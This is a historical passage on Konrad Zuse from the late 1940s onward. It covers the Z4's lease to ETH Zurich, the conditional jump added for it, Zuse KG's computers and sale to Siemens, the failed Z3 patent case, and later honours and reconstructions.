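In 1946 Zuse moved the Z4 to Hopferau, a larger village about 25 kilometres away, and set up an engineering office there, though Rojas dates the office to 1947. Horst Zuse writes that the machine was reassembled in a former flour mill in 1948 and performed some calculations, but that the village had electricity for only a few hours a day and the supply was usually too weak. Konrad Zuse, however, said in 1987 that the Z4 was in full working order within about a year, in a former stable.

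Hollerith, IBM's German subsidiary, heard of the "strange inventor" through a couple in the village. According to Copeland and Sommaruga, Zuse received an option agreement that helped him get by. Zuse himself said in 1987 that the talks led to no contract, because IBM wanted only his patent rights and would not promise that he could continue his development work. He probably meant the development contract he had wanted, which the option on his patents did not provide.

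He had more success with Remington Rand, an American maker of office machines. It first commissioned a punched-card calculator with mechanical switches, as an alternative in case electronics proved unreliable. Zuse placed a row of adding devices between the card reader and the card punch, so that a multiplication could pass through them as a series of additions. He later called this the first pipeline computer. By then he did not believe that mechanical calculators had a future, but the work paid for two or three employees. The M9, a relay calculator for punched-card equipment, followed. In 1968 Zuse put the number delivered at about 30, and in 1987 at about 40, most of them for Switzerland.

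### Stiefel's test and the lease

In 1949 Eduard Stiefel, who had founded an institute for applied mathematics at ETH in Zurich, came to Hopferau to see the Z4. He and his assistant Heinz Rutishauser had recently been to the United States and knew the large computers there. Stiefel gave Zuse a differential equation to solve. Zuse wrote a program for it and punched it onto tape, and the Z4 produced the correct solution.

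ETH leased the machine for five years at 30,000 Swiss francs, with an option to buy it. Stiefel could not get an American computer, and the machines then working at British universities were not for sale. According to Horst Zuse, ETH trusted relays and liked how easy it was to prepare tapes, but had misgivings about the mechanical memory because nobody there had seen one like it.

Zuse founded Zuse KG to carry out the contract, and overhauled the Z4. He enlarged the memory to 64 numbers and added a second tape reader, which could supply subprograms or tables of numbers. ETH also insisted on a conditional jump.

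### Why ETH wanted a conditional jump

Mathematicians often solve an equation by starting with a guess and improving it until it hardly changes. To find the cube root of 10, for example, they can put a guess *x* into the formula (2*x* + 10/*x*²)/3, which gives a better guess, and then repeat this. Starting from 2:

| Pass | New guess | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16667 | 0.16667 |
| 2 | 2.15450 | 0.01216 |
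| 3 | 2.15443 | 0.00007 |

If a change of less than 0.001 is acceptable, three passes are enough. But a worse first guess would need more, and the programmer does not know the number in advance. The original Z4 could repeat the formula on a looped tape, but it could not stop by itself once the change was small enough.

Zuse added instructions that test a result and put +1 in a register if the condition holds and −1 if it doesn't hold. In this example, the program would subtract the size of the change from 0.001 and test whether the answer is at least zero. A conditional stop instruction then ends the calculation if the register holds +1. Otherwise, the tape goes round again.

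The conditional jump worked similarly. On +1, the machine skipped all the instructions up to the next start mark, while on −1 it carried them out. The tape could not run backwards, so programmers still had to glue its ends together to repeat instructions. A loop had to be at least 50 centimetres long to keep it from jamming, so for a short calculation they punched the same instructions several times. Rojas considers the solution unsatisfactory but admires its simplicity.

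Zuse had taken almost 14 years to get to this point. In his autobiography he gave another reason for leaving out the conditional jump, besides the delay and the small memories. He had wanted to limit how complicated the machine's calculations could become. In 1987 he was similarly uneasy about later computers, saying that full automation had led to "a maze of branches and impenetrable procedures". Users of his relay machines, by contrast, had always been able to follow how a calculation was progressing.

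Rojas does not find the explanation in the autobiography convincing either, and still suspects an oversight. He notes that Charles Babbage had planned conditional jumps for his punched-card machine in the nineteenth century.

The version for ETH confirmed that a jump could work from tape, although the instruction is much more useful when the program is held in memory and can jump in either direction. Zuse is unlikely to have overlooked the idea when he planned the Z4. In his thesis draft of 1942–43 he had distinguished "rigid" programs from programs whose course depends on their results, and in 1987 he said that conditional branching had been part of the plans for the Z4. He was trying to finish the machine under bombardment, so delay is a more plausible reason for the missing conditional jump in the Z4 than in the Z1. ENIAC did not have a conditional jump at first either.

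### The Z4 at work

ETH used the Z4 from July 1950 to April 1955. An addition took half a second, a multiplication three seconds and a division six. A typical program performed about 1,000 operations an hour. In 1950 the machine did calculations for the Grande Dixence dam in the Swiss Alps, and Stiefel's institute became a leading centre for scientific and industrial computing.

In the first months, engineers had to readjust the relays, which switched far more often than they would have in a telephone exchange. Parts of the memory sometimes jammed. An experienced programmer also had to check every new program for forbidden sequences of instructions, such as reading a number too soon after storing it, which made the machine stop. Even so, the Z4 was reliable enough to run unattended at night.

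Rojas calls the Z4 the first commercial computer in the world in one chapter, but only the first in continental Europe in others. It reached its customer several months before the first UNIVAC, the American computer usually credited as the first. But the company behind UNIVAC had already sold another electronic computer, BINAC, to an aircraft maker in 1949, though it never worked properly at the customer's site. The Z4 was therefore not the first computer sold, but it has a good claim to be the first that a paying customer could use.

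ETH went on to build its own electronic computer, the ERMETH. In 1955 the Z4 moved to a Franco-German research institute in Saint-Louis, just across the French border from Basel, which used it until 1959. The Z4 is the only one of Zuse's wartime computers that still exists, and it has belonged to the Deutsches Museum in Munich since 1960.

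## Zuse KG, its sale to Siemens and later honours, from 1949

Zuse founded Zuse KG in November 1949 on the basis of the ETH lease. It started in Neukirchen, a village of about 800 people in Hesse, in a building where mail coaches had once changed horses. *Vor 60 Jahren* (Haertel, 2013) names two co-founders: Harro Stucken, who had worked at Henschel, and Alfred Eckhard, who had worked for Zuse in Berlin. They had five employees, according to the IT History Society's *Zuse KG*. In 1957 the company moved to the nearby town of Bad Hersfeld, and from that year the partners were Zuse and his wife.

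The first important German customer was Leitz, the maker of Leica cameras, which ordered the Z5 in 1950. To design a lens, engineers have to trace many rays of light through every surface with the same formulas. Other optics companies followed Leitz, and Zuse said in his 1987 talk that by the mid-1950s he had a virtual monopoly on scientific computers in the central European optics industry.

Surveyors were the second large group of customers. West Germany was combining scattered strips of farmland into larger fields, which meant calculating new boundaries. Zuse KG built the Z11 for this work. At first its programs were wired in, like those of the wartime S1. From 1957 it could read programs from tape.

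| Machine | Year | Technology | Main customers | Number sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z5 | 1953 | Relays | Leitz | 1 |
| Z11 | 1955 | Relays | Surveying offices, optics companies, universities | 48 |
| Z22 | 1957 | About 600 vacuum tubes | Universities, industrial research | 55 or 56 |
| Z23 | 1961 | About 2,700 transistors | Universities, engineering companies | 98 |
| Graphomat | 1961 | Plotter with precision gears | Surveyors, architects, geologists | – |

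Zuse KG's prices fell from DM 300,000 for the Z5 to DM 120,000 for the Z11, then rose to DM 180,000 for a basic Z22 and DM 200,000 for a Z23.

Rojas writes that Zuse KG had delivered 251 computers by 1969. The German patent office's page *Konrad Zuse* gives the same number for the years up to 1967. Neither fits well with the figure of 120 sometimes given for the Z25, a transistor computer of 1963, which would bring the total to over 320. The 251 may come from a count made before production ended.

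### From relays to transistors

Relay computers sold well into the 1950s because the early electronic ones often broke down. But by the middle of the decade, IBM, UNIVAC and manufacturers from Britain, France and the Netherlands all offered tube computers in Germany, as the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum notes in *Computers in post-war Germany*. Zuse had been slow to adopt electronics. In 1950, when new prototypes in other countries were electronic, he was still considering mechanical parts as a cheap substitute for relays and tubes.

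His engineers largely designed the Z22 and Z23, and they broke with the structure of his earlier machines. The Z3 had separate relays for every digit of a number and worked on all the digits together. The Z22 was a serial machine, which sends the digits through the same circuit one after another and so needs far fewer components. A serial adder starts from the right and keeps each carry for the next step. For 6 + 3, or 0110 + 0011 in binary, it does this:

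| Step | Digit of 6 | Digit of 3 | Carry from the last step | Digit of the result | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result, read from the bottom up, is 1001, or 9. The method takes one step per digit, but tubes switched so much faster than relays that this hardly mattered.

The Z22 also kept its program in memory, on a rotating magnetic drum with room for 8,192 numbers or instructions. Zuse had described this idea in his diary in 1938, but he said in 1987 that building such a machine at that time would have been senseless because it needed about 8,000 memory cells and electronic speed. With the program on the drum, a conditional jump could now go backwards.

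According to the Computer History Museum's *Zuse Computers*, the Z22 was unreliable at first but became a workhorse for research. At a reunion described on Horst Zuse's website, former employees recalled that bought-in components did not perform as their makers promised, so the company had to produce almost everything itself.

The Z23 used transistors, which are smaller than tubes and need less power, and came with a compiler for the programming language ALGOL 60. The German Research Foundation subsidised universities that bought one, and many of them started their computer science courses with it. Eighty of the 98 machines went to German customers.

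Zuse himself concentrated on the Graphomat, a computer-controlled drawing table. He began work on it in 1956 and designed the gears, which moved the pen smoothly in any direction. Surveyors wanted very precise maps and at first asked only for the corner points of each plot. The Graphomat later became known outside engineering through Frieder Nake's computer art.

### The search for capital and the sale

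Zuse KG was growing quickly when it ran short of money. The short biography *Konrad Zuse* puts its workforce at about 1,200 in 1964, while Zuse spoke of about 1,000. Also in 1964, the company laid the foundation stone for a new building, according to its brochure *Zuse Z23 Kunden Anwendungen*.

Rojas attributes the company's difficulties to American competition and its late switch to electronics, and adds that the next line of computers cost too much to develop. Zuse also mentioned the rising cost of software. His customers had been small and medium-sized companies and research departments with little money. When the research departments got bigger budgets, they bought bigger computers, which he could not afford to develop.

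The shortage of capital was probably the most serious of these problems. The late start had set the company back several years, but the Z22 and Z23 were electronic and both outsold the Z11. Each new generation of computers needed a larger investment, however, and a partnership owned by a married couple could not raise it by selling shares to the public. IBM, by contrast, could draw on a worldwide business and built its successful 1401 computer in Germany.

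On 4 September 1964 the *Hersfelder Zeitung* reported that Zuse KG was seeking support from Rheinstahl, a steel and engineering group (*Zuse KG sucht Anlehnung an Rheinstahl*, 1964). On 3 October the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* reported that the electrical company Brown Boveri was taking over Zuse KG, by friendly agreement with Rheinstahl (*Brown, Boveri übernimmt Zuse KG*, 1964). Rojas writes that Zuse KG accepted an industrial investor before the sale to Brown Boveri, but does not name the investor. He may mean Rheinstahl, though it is unclear whether Rheinstahl ever invested.

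The patent office says Zuse retired in 1964, whereas Rojas places his retirement after the Siemens takeover. Three managers, not including Zuse, signed the New Year greetings in the company magazine, *ZUSE Forum 8* (1964), which supports the earlier date, at least for his role in management.

Brown Boveri owned Zuse KG only briefly. In 1966 a politician named Strauss, presumably Franz Josef Strauss, feared that Brown Boveri would sell the company to an American group. That September Brown Boveri insisted that Zuse KG would stay in Bad Hersfeld, according to cuttings in the Deutsches Museum's *Artikel zum Verkauf der Zuse KG durch Brown Boveri & Cie* (1966). Newspaper reports in the museum's *Artikel zur Übernahme der Zuse KG durch Siemens* (1967) confirm that Siemens took 70 per cent of the capital in February 1967.

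Siemens acquired the rest of Zuse KG in August 1969. *Siemens AG übernimmt Zuse KG ganz* (*Hersfelder Zeitung*, 1969) reported that Zuse KG would remain a separate company with special tasks, but Rojas dates its liquidation to the same year. Siemens ended production of the Zuse computers.

### The patent on the Z3

Zuse's attempt to patent the Z3 lasted longer than his company's independence. He applied on 16 June 1941, five weeks after the demonstration, but the war seems to have interrupted the examination. The patent office dates his renewed application to 1950, but the Deutsches Museum's catalogue entry for the letters in the case, *Briefwechsel zur Patentanmeldung Z 391 IXb / 42m*, gives 14 November 1951. The patent office published the application, with 51 claims, in December 1952.

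In April 1953 Triumph-Werke, a Nuremberg maker of motorcycles, typewriters and accounting machines, filed an objection to Zuse's patent application. Its attorneys found older patents that overlapped with his claims. The electronics company Telefunken, which had a contract with Zuse for his patents, supported him and supplied attorneys. *How Percy Ludgate's 1909 paper (and IBM) helped thwart Konrad Zuse's Computer Patent* (Coghlan, Randell and Buelow, 2024) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

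In 1958 he reformulated his main claim as a combination of four parts: a memory with numbered cells, a calculating unit, a unit that reads coded instructions, and a selector that decodes them. The coded instructions were meant to distinguish his machine from Charles Babbage's. A selector has fewer inputs than outputs. On the Z3's tape, six hole positions were enough to pick one of 64 memory cells. The first position chooses between two paths, the second splits each into two more, and after six there are 2⁶ = 64 ends. Engineers called this branching circuit a Christmas tree.

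In July 1959 the examiners announced that they intended to grant the patent. They had looked at the work of Babbage, Louis Couffignal in France, Leonardo Torres y Quevedo in Spain and George Stibitz in the United States, and found no machine that matched Zuse's claims.

On 11 January 1960, Triumph's new attorney, Gerhard Hagen, sent the office ten pages about Percy Ludgate, who had published a design for a mechanical computer controlled by perforated paper in Dublin in 1909. Zuse had not known of the design, but its earlier publication still counted against him legally. One of his attorneys wrote to him that "a whole new situation" had arisen.

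Ludgate had written that each row of holes directed one step, such as choosing numbers and multiplying them. Hagen treated this as a code like Zuse's. Zuse replied that the code was a "product of the imagination of the opposing party". Coghlan and colleagues think Zuse may have been wrong to rule out a code, since Ludgate did not specify the format of his instructions. For the same reason, Hagen could not show that Ludgate had used one.

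In 1961 Hagen added Couffignal's 1938 doctoral thesis. The office refused the patent in September 1962, and Zuse appealed to the new Federal Patent Court in Munich.

### The replica as evidence

By then Zuse KG had built a working replica of the Z3. Rojas (2026) explains in *The Reconstructions of Konrad Zuse's Z3 Computer* that the replica was meant to make the design in the application tangible and to support Zuse's claim to have been first. The original was gone, and few people had ever seen it run. Zuse showed the replica at a computer exhibition in Munich from 26 August to 2 September 1962, less than three weeks before the refusal. Other accounts date the replica's construction to 1960 or 1960–61.

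Zuse directed the work from surviving circuit diagrams, sketches and memory. Rojas also mentions a few photographs, although other accounts say no photographs of the original survived. The replica used newer, smaller relays and had one memory cabinet instead of two. It could show that the circuits worked, but because Zuse was both its builder and the applicant, it was weak evidence of exactly what he had built in Berlin in 1941.

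The court rejected the appeal on 14 August 1967. The judges accepted that the machine was new and an advance, and even Triumph's side had acknowledged that Zuse was the first to build such a machine. But they refused the patent "for lack of inventive value", because a patent requires a step that would not have been obvious to a competent engineer. The judges found that Babbage, Ludgate and Couffignal had already described the general concept, and that the Christmas-tree circuit was known from an older patent. The replica could not overcome this objection. The court did not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

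### IBM's part in the case

Sources disagree about who opposed the patent. The patent office lists IBM among the companies that filed objections, and Rojas writes that "the major computer companies" fought Zuse in court. Zuse wrote that only Triumph had filed one, later with IBM's backing. In a 1968 interview he said that Hagen officially represented Triumph "but unofficially, IBM".

The case files support Zuse's version. Coghlan and colleagues found no mention of IBM in them before 1963, when the company asked to inspect two of Zuse's applications. But Hagen had handled patent applications for IBM in 1959 and 1960. In January 1966 one of Zuse's attorneys accused Triumph of getting its information from IBM. Hagen replied in November that Telefunken was advising Zuse, and that if IBM was advising Triumph, Triumph was within its rights. He stopped short of admitting that IBM was involved, but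 he would hardly have defended the arrangement if he could have denied it.

Not everyone at IBM shared Hagen's view of the Z3. Karl Ganzhorn, who headed IBM's German laboratory, had praised the machine in the company's magazine in 1964, and Zuse's attorney quoted him to the court.

How Hagen found Ludgate's paper, which very few people had cited, is still unknown. Hagen may have found it through Ambros Speiser, who had helped run the Z4 in Zurich and left ETH in 1955 to set up IBM's laboratory nearby.

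Zuse said in 1994 that the patent would have covered all computers. The historian Hartmut Petzold doubts that the whole international industry would have paid him licence fees, and leaves open whether a patent could have kept Zuse KG independent for longer. A grant in 1967 would have come too late to do so, since Siemens had by then owned most of the company for six months. If the examiners had granted the patent in 1960, as they intended, Zuse would at least have had something valuable to offer investors in 1964.

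### Retirement and the computing universe

Zuse continued to write, invent and apply for patents. He also worked freelance for Siemens and painted. In 1969 he published *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"), which describes the universe as a "gigantic data processing machine", in the words of the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek. His memoir, *Der Computer – Mein Lebenswerk*, appeared in 1970.

Zuse imagined space as a kind of cellular computer, a grid of cells that all calculate at once. Each cell has a state, such as 0 or 1, and works out its next state from its own and its neighbours'. A very simple rule is that every cell copies the cell on its left:

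| Time | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 0 |

The 1 seems to travel to the right like a particle, although no cell moves. It cannot go faster than one cell per step, so a grid like this has a speed limit, as the universe does in the speed of light. Zuse thought physics might work this way, with far richer rules. He admitted in 1987 that the idea had no experimental evidence, but he expected it to become important.

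From 1987 to 1989 Zuse rebuilt the Z1 with three helpers for the technology museum in Berlin, and had a heart attack halfway through. Siemens and a group of five companies paid for the work, which cost DM 800,000.

Zuse continued to argue for his place in history and was at times somewhat bitter about his lack of recognition abroad. In 1987 he called the Z3 "the first properly functioning computer in the world". Rojas writes that Zuse always considered himself the only inventor of the computer, but the patent office quotes him calling Babbage its "real father". The two views are compatible if Zuse credited Babbage with the idea and himself with the first machine that worked.

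In 1995, the year Zuse turned 85, Tech Monitor reported that Springer had published his memoir in English and that a British company was making a documentary about him. Students and admirers were visiting him at home. He died in Hünfeld on 18 December.

### Honours

The Technical University in Berlin gave Zuse the first of his eight honorary doctorates in 1956. His main awards were:

| Year | Honour |
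|---|---|
| 1964 | Werner von Siemens Ring, with Fritz Leonhardt and Walter Schottky |
| 1965 | Harry H. Goode Memorial Award, with George Stibitz |
| 1969 | Wilhelm Exner Medal |
| 1972 | Great Cross of Merit of the Federal Republic of Germany |
| 1999 | Fellow of the Computer History Museum in California (posthumous) |

The Zuse Institute Berlin has been named after him since 1984. The German Informatics Society's highest honour is the Konrad Zuse Medal, according to its leaflet *Konrad Zuse*, and the central association of the German building trade has a medal of the same name. The finance ministry issued a commemorative coin in 2010 for his hundredth birthday.

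### Later reconstructions of the Z3

The 1962 replica has been in the Deutsches Museum since the late 1960s. Rojas describes three later machines, each of which reproduces different parts of the original:

| Builder and date | What it reproduces | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Rojas and colleagues, Berlin, 2001 | Memory and calculating unit, built with relays | Modern electronics control the steps, and a PC replaces the console and tape |
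| Horst Zuse, 2010 | Approximate size, both memory cabinets, the console and the relay logic | Time-delay relays replace the stepping switches |
| Christof Traber, Switzerland, 2021–24 | Relay logic and stepping switches | 31 memory cells instead of 64, and a chain of relays replaces the motor-driven drum |

Rojas and Traber both worked from the 1941 patent application. Small lights in the Berlin machine show the data moving between the relays, so it is a good model of the Z3's arithmetic but not of how people operated it.

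Horst Zuse's version, the Z3r, comes closest to the original in size and appearance. It has about 2,500 modern relays. A demonstrator can use about sixty push-buttons under a flap in the console to control parts of the machine down to a single bit. The Z3r is now in the German Museum of Technology in Berlin.

Traber's machine is closer to the original in how it controls a calculation, because it has real stepping switches and no electronics apart from some diodes. Its prototype tape reader reads only four of the eight hole positions in each row, so programs cannot yet access the whole memory. The machine is in Derendingen, near Solothurn, where visitors can see it calculate on the last Saturday of each month.
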